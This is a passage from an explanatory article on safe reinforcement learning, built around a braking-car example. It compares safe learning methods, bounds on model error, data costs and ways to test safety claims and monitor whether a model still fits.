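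SBSRL's developers, some of whom also worked on the other method, later compared the two on the five simulated tasks mentioned above. SBSRL earned more reward while staying within budget. Both methods used the same recorded data, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with an excellent prior policy from another source.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Dyna-SAuR needs a definition of failure and an initial set of recorded interactions, but not a safe starting policy or a physical model. It trains a safety filter entirely inside the learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that avoids both failure and the model's uncertain region. Reaching either ends the simulated run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99.

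For a single action between −1 and 1, such as a push on the cart, the filter network outputs a number u between −1 and 1. The sign of u gives the safer direction, and its size determines how many actions the filter blocks. The filter permits every action above −0.5 if u is 0.25, but only those above 0.5 if u is 0.75. Training also penalises large values of u, since a filter that blocked almost everything would prevent the agent from doing its task.

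Once the filter is trained, the agent learns the task on the real system with the filter in place. The new data improve the model and enlarge the area where model uncertainty is low, so the next filter can be less strict. The agent has no explicit reason to seek informative data, so it discovers new states through random variation in its actions and changes in its policy.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart and pole and a two-legged walker, with ten runs per task. It had at most one failure per run on the cart and pole, and at least 100 times fewer failures than the competing methods on both tasks. It earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart and pole, and about as much as a standard CMDP algorithm on the walker. A similar method without any safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

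On the walker, the area where the model is certain grew less, and the reward soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues see exploration in large state spaces as a limitation and suggest adding active exploration. That would probably help, but the filter currently treats the edge of the certain area as a failure, so the agent would need a rule for when to approach it.

### Comparing the requirements and results

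| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | How it explores | Violations during learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSRL | A prior model with a known error bound, and a policy that is safe under every initial model | Requires a minimum amount of uncertainty along the path | Average cost within budget on the pendulum, cart and race car | Near the optimum on the pendulum and cart; above the starting policy on the race car |
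| ActSafe | A set of safe policies and limits on how sharply the dynamics and cost change | Ignores the task for a fixed number of episodes | Significantly fewer than competing methods on large benchmarks | Nearly optimal at the end in theory; slower than SBSRL on the pendulum |
| SOOPER | A prior policy that can take over safely from any state | Adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward | Average cost within budget on five simulated tasks and the race car | About twice that of the prior policy on the race car |
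| Dyna-SAuR | A definition of failure and an initial set of recorded interactions | Relies on random variation inside the certain area | At most one failure per run on the cart and pole | Highest of the safe methods on the cart and pole; similar to a CMDP algorithm on the walker |

The violation column mixes two standards. Dyna-SAuR's figures count individual failures, while the other methods limit expected cost.

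A designer who already has a reasonable physical model can learn only the correction to it. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated cart and pole and a simulated drone. The agent explores by planning with a randomly chosen correction that fits the data, while a control barrier function with a conformal margin checks its actions. The paper's safety theorem has the same gap as Kwon and colleagues' theorem, since it treats a long-run coverage rate as a guarantee for each step.

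All these methods learn a single set of dynamics that stays the same from one episode to the next. If the road freezes overnight, a speed limit the car learned for a μ of 0.5 is far too high. In SBSRL, ActSafe and SOOPER, collecting data on ice doesn't fix this, because these methods never put a discarded model back into the uncertainty set. The designer has to either include road conditions in the model's inputs or restore the original set whenever conditions may have changed and let the car start again at 9.9 m/s.

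## Deciding how much accuracy to pay for

A car that goes back to 9.9 m/s after every frost loses time on each trip. Its designer could buy a friction sensor, pay for more test drives, accept the lost time or keep the car off the road in cold weather. To compare these options, the designer needs to know how much harm a model error can cause, how much data it takes to reduce the error, and how much caution reduces performance.

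### How model error becomes cost error

Let ε be the L1 error in the model's transition probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states. For example, suppose a car slips with probability 1.05 per cent per step, but the model uses 1.00 per cent. The model's probability of slipping is then 0.0005 too low and its probability of not slipping is 0.0005 too high, so ε is 0.001.

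If each step costs at most 1 and ε is the largest such error in any state, the expected discounted cost of a policy in the model differs from its real cost by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

This is the simulation lemma as given in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 4.95, while the highest possible total cost is 100. A designer with a budget of 10 therefore has to keep the simulated cost below 5.05.

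At each step, the model puts at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. The future cost from a wrong state can differ from that of the right state by up to 1/(1 − γ), so a single step adds at most γε/(2(1 − γ)) to the error. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ).

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). At ten steps per second, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 10 s and a γ of 0.999 gives about 100 s. With the longer horizon, the same ε of 0.001 gives a bound of 499.5, about half the highest possible cost of 1,000. Errors in the cost function matter less because they don't affect where the system goes next. An error of 0.001 in the cost of every step adds at most 0.1 when γ is 0.99.

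Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the damage when ε is large, because it keeps charging for new errors after the model has already misplaced all the probability. Their own bound for a known cost function is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

which gives 4.72 instead of 4.95 in the example. They also prove with a two-state example that no smaller bound is possible. In terms of cost, suppose a real car leaves the road with probability 0.0005 per step and then incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, while in the model it never leaves the road. The model predicts a cost of 0, and the real expected cost is 4.72.

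The bound is much smaller if a crash incurs a cost of 1 once and ends the episode. The future cost can then be wrong by at most 1 instead of 100, so the total error is at most 0.0495. But the budget for such a problem is also smaller. If it is 0.01 crashes per trip, the possible error is about five times the budget, and ε would have to fall to about 0.0002 to reduce the error to the size of the budget.

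Since better analysis can't shrink the worst case any further, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from what the model learns to predict well. For the braking car, small errors in the predicted motion during gentle cruising do no harm, but an error in the peak tyre force can be fatal. A low average error on recorded data can therefore be misleading. The 2022 survey's version of the lemma uses this average error but adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. That term can be large if the data come from gentle driving and the new policy brakes hard.

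Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, warn that a team can waste resources on precise modelling where learning a policy directly would be enough. Their method, SPOWL, trains its model to predict rewards, costs and their long-run totals, without reconstructing the full observation. At each step, SPOWL compares a planned action with one from a cautious policy, and takes the planned action only if its predicted reward is at least as high and its predicted cost is no higher. This limits the damage from a bad plan, but the cautious policy also learns from states that the model predicts, so an error in the modelled friction could affect both sides of the comparison.

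### The price of data

To estimate the probability that the car slips in a given situation, the designer can repeat the situation n times and count the slips. Hoeffding's inequality states that the measured rate is within w of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the trials are independent and

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2w²)

At 95 per cent confidence, an accuracy of 0.02 takes 4,612 trials and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 18,445. At one full stop per minute, these trials would take 77 and 307 hours of continuous braking, respectively. The table combines these counts with the error bounds for γ = 0.99, assuming that every situation has only two outcomes, slipping or not, and that the estimates are equally accurate everywhere.

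| Error in slip probability | Trials per situation | ε | Simulation lemma | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 0.04 | 198 | 66.4 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 0.02 | 99.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.005 | 73,778 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.0005 | 7.4 million | 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |

The original lemma is useless in the first row, because no policy's cost can exceed 100. Even the better bound leaves the cost almost unknown after 18,445 trials. Collecting the last row's trials for a single situation would take 14 years of braking once a minute.

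Raising confidence takes fewer extra trials than improving accuracy. If the designer has 1,000 combinations of state and action and wants all the estimates to be within 0.02 at once, each combination needs 13,246 trials instead of 4,612. Most of the increase comes from repeating the trials for all 1,000 combinations, which brings the total to about 13 million. An equation such as v²/(2μg) avoids most of these trials because, if the equation is right, one measurement of μ applies at every speed and distance.

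Hoeffding's inequality also requires more trials than necessary for rare events, because it holds for every probability, including 0.5, where results vary most. If the measured slip rate is 1 per cent, the upper end of an exact binomial interval falls below 2 per cent after about 800 trials, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445. Both counts assume that the trials are independent and take place in the conditions in which the car will drive.

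### Why a small slack makes exact safety expensive

These counts are for estimating probabilities. The designer wants a policy that stays within budget and earns nearly as much reward as possible, which doesn't require every probability to be equally accurate. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how much data it takes to find such a policy in a problem with S states and A actions. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state from the true probabilities for any state and action.

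Let ℓ be the reward that the designer is willing to lose compared with the best policy. If the policy may also exceed the budget by ℓ, the number of samples grows as

SA / ((1 − γ)³ℓ²)

which is the same as for a problem with no constraint at all. If the expected cost must stay within the budget exactly, it grows as

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ℓ²ζ²)

where ζ is the slack of the safest possible policy, which may be larger than the slack of the policy the designer already knows. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

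The factor 1/ζ² comes from the safety margin. Suppose the best policy uses the whole budget B, and the designer's estimate of its cost may be wrong by up to Δ. To be sure of meeting B, the designer has to train against a budget of B − Δ. One way to meet this tighter budget is to run the safest policy in a randomly chosen fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. This lowers the average cost by Δ and, if the best policy earns G more reward than the safest one, lowers the average reward by GΔ/ζ.

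If G is 10 and the tolerated loss is 1, the margin Δ can be one tenth of the slack. The designer then has to know the cost to within 0.5 if the slack is 5, or to within 0.1 if the slack is 1, which takes 25 times as much data. In the worst case, G is as large as 1/(1 − γ), which accounts for the two extra factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the second formula.

Satisfying the constraint exactly therefore multiplies the data required by about 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². When γ is 0.99, this factor is 100 for a slack ζ of 10 and 10,000 for a slack of 1. Enlarging the slack is often cheaper than collecting this much data. For example, if the budget is 10 and better brakes reduce the safest policy's cost from 9 to 5, the slack rises from 1 to 5 and the data requirement falls by a factor of 25.

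Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the second formula up to logarithmic factors. They construct a family of problems whose transition probabilities differ only slightly. An algorithm with too few samples can't tell these problems apart, so in at least one of them it is too likely to break the constraint or give up more than ℓ in reward. The bound covers the worst case, and a particular car may need less data. Exact satisfaction still means only that the expected cost meets the constraint, and it holds with high probability over the samples.

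### Later refinements

On a real road, nobody can place the car in an arbitrary state to take a sample. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, replace the simulator with ordinary episodes of K steps, and the slack has the same effect. The zero-violation guarantee applies to the algorithm's final policy. Earlier policies may exceed the budget, although the paper bounds the total excess.

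Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study systems that run indefinitely, where the constraint limits the long-run average cost per step. They also prove that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable when the constraint must be satisfied exactly. In the table, h combines how long the system takes to settle with how much its starting state affects later results.

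| Result | Source of data | Violation up to ℓ allowed | Budget met exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | Simulator, discounted cost | SA/((1 − γ)³ℓ²) samples | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ℓ²ζ²) samples |
| Wei and colleagues | Simulator, long-run average cost | SAh/ℓ² samples | SAh/(ℓ²ζ²) samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Episodes of K steps | SAK³/ℓ² episodes | SAK⁵/(ℓ²ζ²) episodes |

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack for several constraints as the largest margin by which one policy can satisfy all of them together. Adding a constraint can therefore make learning require more samples, even if the designer already has a policy that meets it. For example, braking early and hard leaves a lot of slack when the only constraint is on the risk of hitting something in front, but very little when a second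 constraint limits the risk of being hit from behind.

All the formulas in the table contain the number of states, which is infinite for a car with continuous speed and position. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) avoids this dependence by assuming that a small number of learned features describe the transitions. Over n rounds of deployment, both the lost reward and the total violation grow at most as n^(3/4) divided by the slack. The bound on the average per round falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper proves no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm may exist.

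The designer usually knows a safe policy but not the safest one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, treat the two slacks separately. Their algorithm has to keep the expected cost within budget in every episode, including during learning. It does so by choosing at random between a policy it wants to test and a known safe policy. If the tested policy's expected cost could be as high as w, and the safe policy's is at most β, the safe policy runs with probability

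(w − B) / (w − β)

Suppose the budget B is 10 and w is 14. If β is 9, the agent can run the new policy in 20 per cent of episodes. If β is 5, it can do so in 56 per cent, so a starting policy with more slack lets it learn much faster.

Zuo and Stradi therefore search for a safer policy first. Starting from a known slack d, their algorithm finds a policy with at least half the largest possible slack ζ in about 1/(dζ) episodes, then uses it as the new safe policy. The total performance lost over n episodes grows as

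√n/ζ + 1/(dζ)

compared with √n/d if the agent keeps its original safe policy. They prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithms. With a d of 0.1, a ζ of 2 and 10,000 episodes, the first expression is 55 and the second is 1,000, leaving out the other factors. It is therefore worth improving the fallback policy before improving the task policy.

The random choice satisfies the constraint only on average. In the first example, one episode in five uses a policy whose expected cost may be 14, although the budget is 10. This could be acceptable for energy use, but not if the designer promised a limit for every trip.

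### The price of caution

With 50 m of clear road, the car can drive at √(2μg × 50), so 1 km takes about 31.9/√μ seconds. The last column shows what happens if the car relies on a guaranteed μ while driving on ice whose true μ is 0.1.

| Guaranteed μ | Time for 1 km | Time saved over previous row | Impact speed on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 s | | No impact |
| 0.3 | 58 s | 43 s | 14.0 m/s |
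| 0.6 | 41 s | 17 s | 22.1 m/s |
| 0.8 | 36 s | 6 s | 26.2 m/s |

Most of the benefit comes from ruling out ice. Raising the guarantee from 0.3 to 0.6 saves another 17 s, but an error on ice then releases 2.5 times as much energy. The higher guarantee also creates a new danger on wet roads. If the true μ is 0.5, a car that relies on 0.6 hits the obstacle at 9.9 m/s, while a car that relies on 0.3 stops in time.

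Safety margins also add more travel time on slippery roads. Lowering the assumed μ by 0.05 adds 5.6 s per kilometre if the estimate is 0.3, but only 1.2 s if it is 0.8. Measurements that make such a margin unnecessary therefore save almost five times as much time on the slippery road.

### Sensor, data, margin or restriction

To choose between the options, the designer has to express the time saved and the risk in the same units. The following figures are invented for illustration. Ice covers 5 per cent of the distance the car travels, and μ is at least 0.3 everywhere else. Once every 10,000 km, an obstacle appears at the limit of the 50 m clear view. Time is worth €18 an hour, or 0.5 cents a second, and a crash costs €200,000. The designer also accepts at most one crash in 10 million km.

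In this example, a car that always assumes ice never crashes. If it always assumed a μ of 0.3 instead, it would save 21 cents per kilometre on roads without ice but crash once every 200,000 km, which is 50 times the limit. The crashes would cost €1 per kilometre on average.

A sensor that certifies a μ of 0.3 saves nearly the same time. Let m be the probability that it gives this certificate on ice. The crashes then cost €m per kilometre, against a saving of 20 cents, so on average the sensor pays for itself in use if m is below 20 per cent. But the limit on crashes requires

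m ≤ crash limit / (share of ice × obstacle rate) = 10⁻⁷ / (0.05 × 10⁻⁴) = 2 per cent

The safety constraint is therefore ten times stricter than the cost-benefit test. The road classifier tested by Hariharan and colleagues missed 8 per cent of its snow and ice samples, so it would pass the cost-benefit test but fail the safety constraint.

When m is exactly 2 per cent, using the sensor gains 18.3 cents per kilometre over always assuming ice. A €2,000 sensor would pay for itself after about 11,000 km.

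The designer could also keep the car off the road on cold days. Suppose these days account for 10 per cent of the planned distance and include all the ice, and each cancelled kilometre costs €1. The designer can then assume a μ of 0.3 on the remaining days, without a sensor, for a net gain of 9.2 cents per planned kilometre. This is better than the sensor for a car that will travel less than about 22,000 km. If a cancelled kilometre costs more than €1.92, as it might for an ambulance, driving slowly is better than cancelling.

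More data are worth buying only if they could change the decision. Suppose the sensor's miss rate is either 1 or 8 per cent and the designer considers both equally likely. Without a test, the designer can't rely on the sensor and restricts the car to warm days. A test has an even chance of showing that the sensor is good enough. Compared with the restriction, a good sensor gains about €8,070 per car over a life of 100,000 km, after its purchase price. The test is therefore worth half of this, about €4,030 per car.

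If each trial on ice costs €100, the 800 trials needed for an exact binomial interval cost €80,000. That is far too much for one car but worthwhile for a fleet of 20, because every car can use the result. Hoeffding's inequality would require 18,445 trials, which would be worthwhile only for a fleet of about 460 or more. If the limit were one crash in 100 million km, m would have to be at most 0.2 per cent. Neither possible sensor would qualify, so the test would be worth nothing.

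In this example, a car that travels little is best served by the restriction if it can stay at home, and by the wider margin if it can't. A sensor suits a car that travels a long way, if its miss rate meets the safety limit. Collecting data suits a fleet, when the result is uncertain enough to affect the choice. These choices depend on the invented figures, especially the obstacle rate, which would be hard to measure.

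### Measuring over-conservatism

Conservatism can also come from the training method. Many safe learning algorithms use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the future safety violations from each action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains this network to overestimate the probability of failure, so that the agent avoids actions whose risk it doesn't know.

The overestimate can also make learning harder. The policy improves by moving in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. If the critic gives both braking and coasting a cost close to the maximum, the policy gets little information about which is safer. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which raises the estimated cost mainly where the critic is uncertain and the risk is high.

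USC measures the uncertainty u of each recorded state and action by how strongly that sample would influence the critic's parameters. It weights the conservative part of the training objective by log(1 + u), and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, it takes the most uncertain samples and moves their estimated costs towards those of nearby samples with low uncertainty. This smooths the estimates where data are sparse. For a braking car, it could also smooth away a real jump in cost at the speed where the car can no longer stop in time.

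Bethell and colleagues compared USC with a plain critic, a conservative critic and DDPG, a standard algorithm that ignored the constraint in these tests. They used four tasks with a simulated car, one with a robot arm (FetchReach) and one with a running robot (HalfCheetah). Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | DDPG | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
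| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

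The abstract reports about 40 per cent fewer safety violations. The results section gives a similar figure only for CarButton1, where USC's cost was 37 per cent lower than DDPG's. The other two critics had slightly lower costs than USC on that task. USC's advantage was its reward, which was 16 per cent higher than the conservative critic's, with a cost 8 per cent higher. On CarButton2, the plain critic had by far the lowest cost but earned only a third of USC's reward.

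This is reasonable evidence that USC reduces over-conservatism, and weaker evidence that it makes agents safer. Many of the differences in cost are small compared with the reported spread, which is about 2 on either side of USC's average on the CarButton tasks. The number the paper lists beside each task is presumably its cost limit. If so, USC met the limit only on CarGoal1 and FetchReach.

The team also compared each critic's map of predicted costs on CarGoal2 with the true costs. The error in the direction of the cost gradient was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the plain critic and 0.10 for USC. This supports the explanation that uniform overestimates mislead the policy. The conservative critic still separated safe areas from unsafe ones best, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for USC.

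The reward lost to USC's smoothing step, one source of its caution, depends heavily on the task. On HalfCheetah, USC earned a reward of 6.64 at a cost of 0.62 without the step. Adding it cut the cost to 0.20 but also cut the reward by 43 per cent. On the other five tasks, the step lowered the cost with little or no loss of reward.

### Guaranteed safety for AI systems in general

The same questions about accuracy arise when trying to guarantee the safety of AI systems of every kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining three components to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability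 of a violation.

A braking filter is a small example. Its world model is the stopping-distance formula with a range for μ, its specification forbids reaching the obstacle, and its verifier is a proof that the filter's rule prevents this for every μ in the range. For a general AI system, the model would have to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which could include how people respond if the system writes software or advises a government.

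The main objection is that nobody can build such a model accurately enough. The way errors accumulate supports this objection if the model must be learned from data alone. Suppose the guarantee allows a one-in-a-million probability of harm over 1,000 steps. Model errors may then add at most 10⁻⁹ to the probability of harm at each step. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion independent trials for each situation, even if none of them failed.

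*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this objection by noting that the model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The model may also allow for more than could actually happen, where that is feasible. The car doesn't need an accurate value of μ, only a range that contains it, and no trials are needed if physics or engineering knowledge already establishes the lower end of that range. However, using a range can make the car drive more conservatively, for example by taking 101 s instead of 58 s to cover 1 km.

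This reply is convincing for a train or a braking car, where engineers know the relevant quantities and can bound them. It is much weaker for an AI system that deals with people, because nobody has a comparable list of the ways it could cause harm. A narrow model may leave out an important one, as a model with constant μ leaves out aquaplaning. A model broad enough to be safe may allow almost any outcome after any action, so the verifier would reject every useful action. Limiting what the system may do makes the model easier to build but gives up the generality that made the proposal attractive.

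Research from 2026 has come closest to such guarantees in small, well-defined problems. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has all three components, and its proof holds if the probability intervals are correct, but the team tested it only on simulated tasks. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also partly funded the research on USC, which lowers measured costs in simulation but provides no verified bound on the probability of harm.

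## Testing a safety claim and detecting a wrong model

An assessor deciding whether to approve a safe learning system usually sees a theorem with its assumptions and a record of tests with few or no violations. The theorem holds only if the model fits the real system, and the tests cover only the conditions that occurred during testing. The assessor has to know exactly what the designer claims before judging either kind of evidence.

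### Five questions for the designer

A claim that a car "brakes safely 99 per cent of the time" is too vague to test. If it refers to single decisions, a car that makes ten decisions per second makes an unsafe one every ten seconds on average. If it refers to trips, one trip in a hundred includes at least one unsafe decision. The table lists the questions an assessor should ask.

| Question | Why it matters for the braking car |
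|---|---|
| Which form of constraint? | A limit on average cost allows some collisions, while a limit at every step allows none. |
| Over which models? | A guarantee for every μ between 0.3 and 0.8 does not cover ice. |
| With what probability, and per what? | At one crash per 10,000 trips, a car that makes ten trips a day has a 31 per cent chance of crashing within a year. |
| From which starting states? | No filter can save a car that is already too fast for the road ahead. |
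| During training or only afterwards? | A policy that is safe now may have crashed hundreds of times while it learned. |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues work out what a shield's model must contain. Their shield needs a list of the transitions that can occur, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of bad states, the list must include every transition that can occur. It may also include transitions that never happen, though these make the shield more cautious. If the shield also has to ensure that the agent can reach its goal, the list must be exact. Otherwise, a car could wait forever at a barrier that opens in the model but not in reality.

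Published results can leave out difficult starting states. In the cruise-control experiments described below, Fulton and Platzer mention 20,000 possible starting states, but their tables cover only 12,848. They omitted states from which even the hardest braking ends in a crash. The omission is fair when comparing two policies, since neither could have avoided those crashes. But a real car can enter such a state when another driver cuts in, so an estimate of its crash risk should include them.

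### How little a clean record shows

If a system has a violation probability p per run, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the largest p that remains is about

3/n

A hundred clean runs show only that the violation rate is below about 3 per cent. To claim less than one violation in 10,000 runs, the designer needs 30,000 clean runs. At one run a minute, day and night, that takes about three weeks.

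A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 runs. If the designer changes the policy after the violation, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

Even a system that meets the limit will often fail this test. If the true rate is one in 20,000, half the claimed limit, the chance of 30,000 clean runs is 22 per cent. A designer who relies on counting clean runs alone needs a true rate of about one in 285,000, far lower than the claim requires, for a 90 per cent chance of passing.

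The same calculation applies to real fleets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported in June 2026 that its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious or fatal injury. It estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a 30 per cent chance of having none. The record is consistent with a rate up to 2.5 times the human one, and ruling out anything worse than the human rate would take about 13.5 million miles without such a crash. For Atlanta, the company claims statistical significance only for the more common crashes that deploy an airbag or cause any injury.

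The record of the whole fleet is much stronger. Over more than 220 million miles, Waymo reports 94 per cent fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, or 47 fewer. That means about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, which would put the true rate below about 16 per cent of the human rate if the benchmark is right. The analysis is Waymo's own and covers the roads and weather in which the company chose to drive.

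### Testing each condition separately

If ice occurs on 1 per cent of trips, 300 randomly chosen test runs will include about three on ice, with a 5 per cent chance of including none. If all 300 runs are clean, they give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the overall violation rate, but three clean runs on ice are consistent with a violation rate of up to 63 per cent on ice. A car that crashed on every icy trip and no others would crash on only 1 per cent of all trips.

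The designer can fix this by choosing the number of runs for each surface. With 100 clean runs each on dry road, wet road and ice, the bound is about 3 per cent for each surface. It rises to about 4 per cent if all three bounds have to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence. The designer loses some precision about the average trip but learns far more about ice. To estimate the overall rate, the designer weights each surface's rate by how often that surface occurs in use, so a mistake about the frequency of ice can still distort that estimate.

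Combining conditions multiplies the number of runs needed. Four surfaces, three speeds, two sets of tyres and two slopes make 48 combinations, and 300 runs of each would take 14,400 runs. Some combinations can be ruled out by physical reasoning. If the car stops in time on ice, downhill, with worn tyres and at its highest permitted speed, it should stop in time in the easier cases too. This reasoning works for braking before a fixed obstacle, but not for every danger, because a car that brakes hard on a dry road is more likely to be hit from behind than one that can barely slow down.

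### Stress tests and filter interventions

Tests inside the training range can't show how quickly a system becomes unsafe outside it. To find out, the designer changes one condition at a time until the system fails. A car designed for a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 drives at 17.2 m/s with 50 m of clear road ahead. It stops in time if μ is 0.3, but hits the obstacle at 4.4 m/s if μ is 0.28 and at 9.9 m/s if μ is 0.2. If μ is 0.3 but the brakes respond 0.3 s late, it hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s. The car has no margin for either error, and a thousand runs with μ at 0.3 and prompt brakes would not reveal this.

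A stress test measures how close a system is to failing, but it can't give the probability of failure because the test conditions aren't a random sample. Its value depends on which conditions the tester thinks to change. Delay, slope and aquaplaning are useful choices for the car because a simple friction model leaves them out.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a similar combination of tests for winter driving. The company drives in snowy regions, makes its cars lose traction on ice at closed courses, and simulates rare events such as the extreme snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. The post gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how well the cars did.

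Counting a filter's interventions shows how much a test result without violations depends on the filter. Two policies might each complete a test without a violation, even though the filter changed 2 in 10,000 of the first policy's decisions and 2,000 in 10,000 of the second's. If the filter fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, an unsafe decision will get past it about once in 5 million decisions with the first policy and once in 5,000 with the second. At ten decisions per second, that is about once every 139 hours for the first and once every eight minutes for the second.

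A low intervention count can also mean that the filter is too permissive. A filter that assumes dry road will rarely intervene on ice, where it is needed most. The designer can tell the two explanations apart by running the policy in simulation with the filter off and counting how many of the violations the filter would have prevented. Recording the smallest distance left after each stop also helps, since many near misses are a warning even if no violation has occurred yet.

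Carr and colleagues found that agents without a shield behaved unsafely during learning and sometimes after it. Agents that had learned with a shield could mimic it if it was phased out slowly. They note that an agent that suddenly loses its shield still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions, because it has come to rely on the shield. Testing a policy with the shield in place therefore gives little assurance that the policy is safe without it.

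### What benchmarks leave out

Much research on safe reinforcement learning compares methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks OpenAI released in 2019, or its successors. A robot has to reach a target or press a button among hazards, and each step inside a hazard usually counts as one violation. With the common limit of 25 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy can spend 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards and still be considered safe.

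These tasks are useful for comparing algorithms because each one faces the same problem. But the standard versions keep the dynamics fixed, so they don't test how a policy handles a change such as ice on the road. The robot's simulated sensors don't fail in fog, and it can pass through a hazard and continue undamaged, whereas a car can't continue after a serious crash. Papers often report the trained policy's average cost, which hides both the worst episodes and the violations during learning.

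Some teams have filled part of this gap. Kwon and colleagues tested their robots with unfamiliar masses and friction, and As and colleagues changed properties that training had held fixed. But in both cases, the people who designed the method also chose the changes. An outside tester would be more likely to choose a change that the method can't handle.

Safety tests also usually cover too few training runs. Three runs with 100 clean test episodes each give 300 clean episodes, so the 3/n rule gives a bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate of a policy chosen at random from those three. If the designer plans to train a new policy with the same algorithm for each new car, the relevant sample size is three, and up to 63 per cent of new policies could be unsafe.

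### Comparing predicted with observed motion

No test programme covers every road, so the car should also check its model while it drives. A run-time monitor predicts the next state from the current state and action, then compares the prediction with the measurement. If the difference is too large to be noise, the model is wrong for the present conditions.

Suppose the car compares predicted and measured speeds every 0.1 s, and Gaussian noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. An alarm threshold of 0.15 m/s would cause a false alarm about every 37 s, and a threshold of 0.25 m/s would cause one about every 48 hours. If the model uses a μ of 0.8 but the road is icy, full braking produces a difference of 0.69 m/s in the first 0.1 s, which triggers the alarm at once.

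Braking at 2 m/s² on the same ice produces a difference of 0.10 m/s, too small to reach either threshold. A monitor that compares speeds over a full second would measure a difference of 1.0 m/s, but it takes ten times as long to respond. Braking at 0.9 m/s² produces no difference, so the monitor, like the friction estimators, cannot detect the low friction.

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives monitors from a model by formal proof. It produces a controller monitor, which checks whether the chosen action is one that the proof allows, and a model monitor, which also checks the resulting motion. For Fulton and Platzer's simple car model, the position x and speed v after t seconds of acceleration at the rate A should be

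v′ = v + At and x′ = x + vt + At²/2

Measurements pass the model monitor if they match these equations or the corresponding pair for constant speed. The proof guarantees that the model allows any motion that passes the monitor. Real sensor readings never match an equation exactly, so a practical model must include a term for disturbances, and a larger term makes the monitor less sensitive.

### Proved actions while the model fits

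Fulton and Platzer combined these monitors with reinforcement learning in 2018, in a method called Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Use the model monitor to check whether the last transition fits the model.
2. If it does, choose among the actions that the controller monitor allows.
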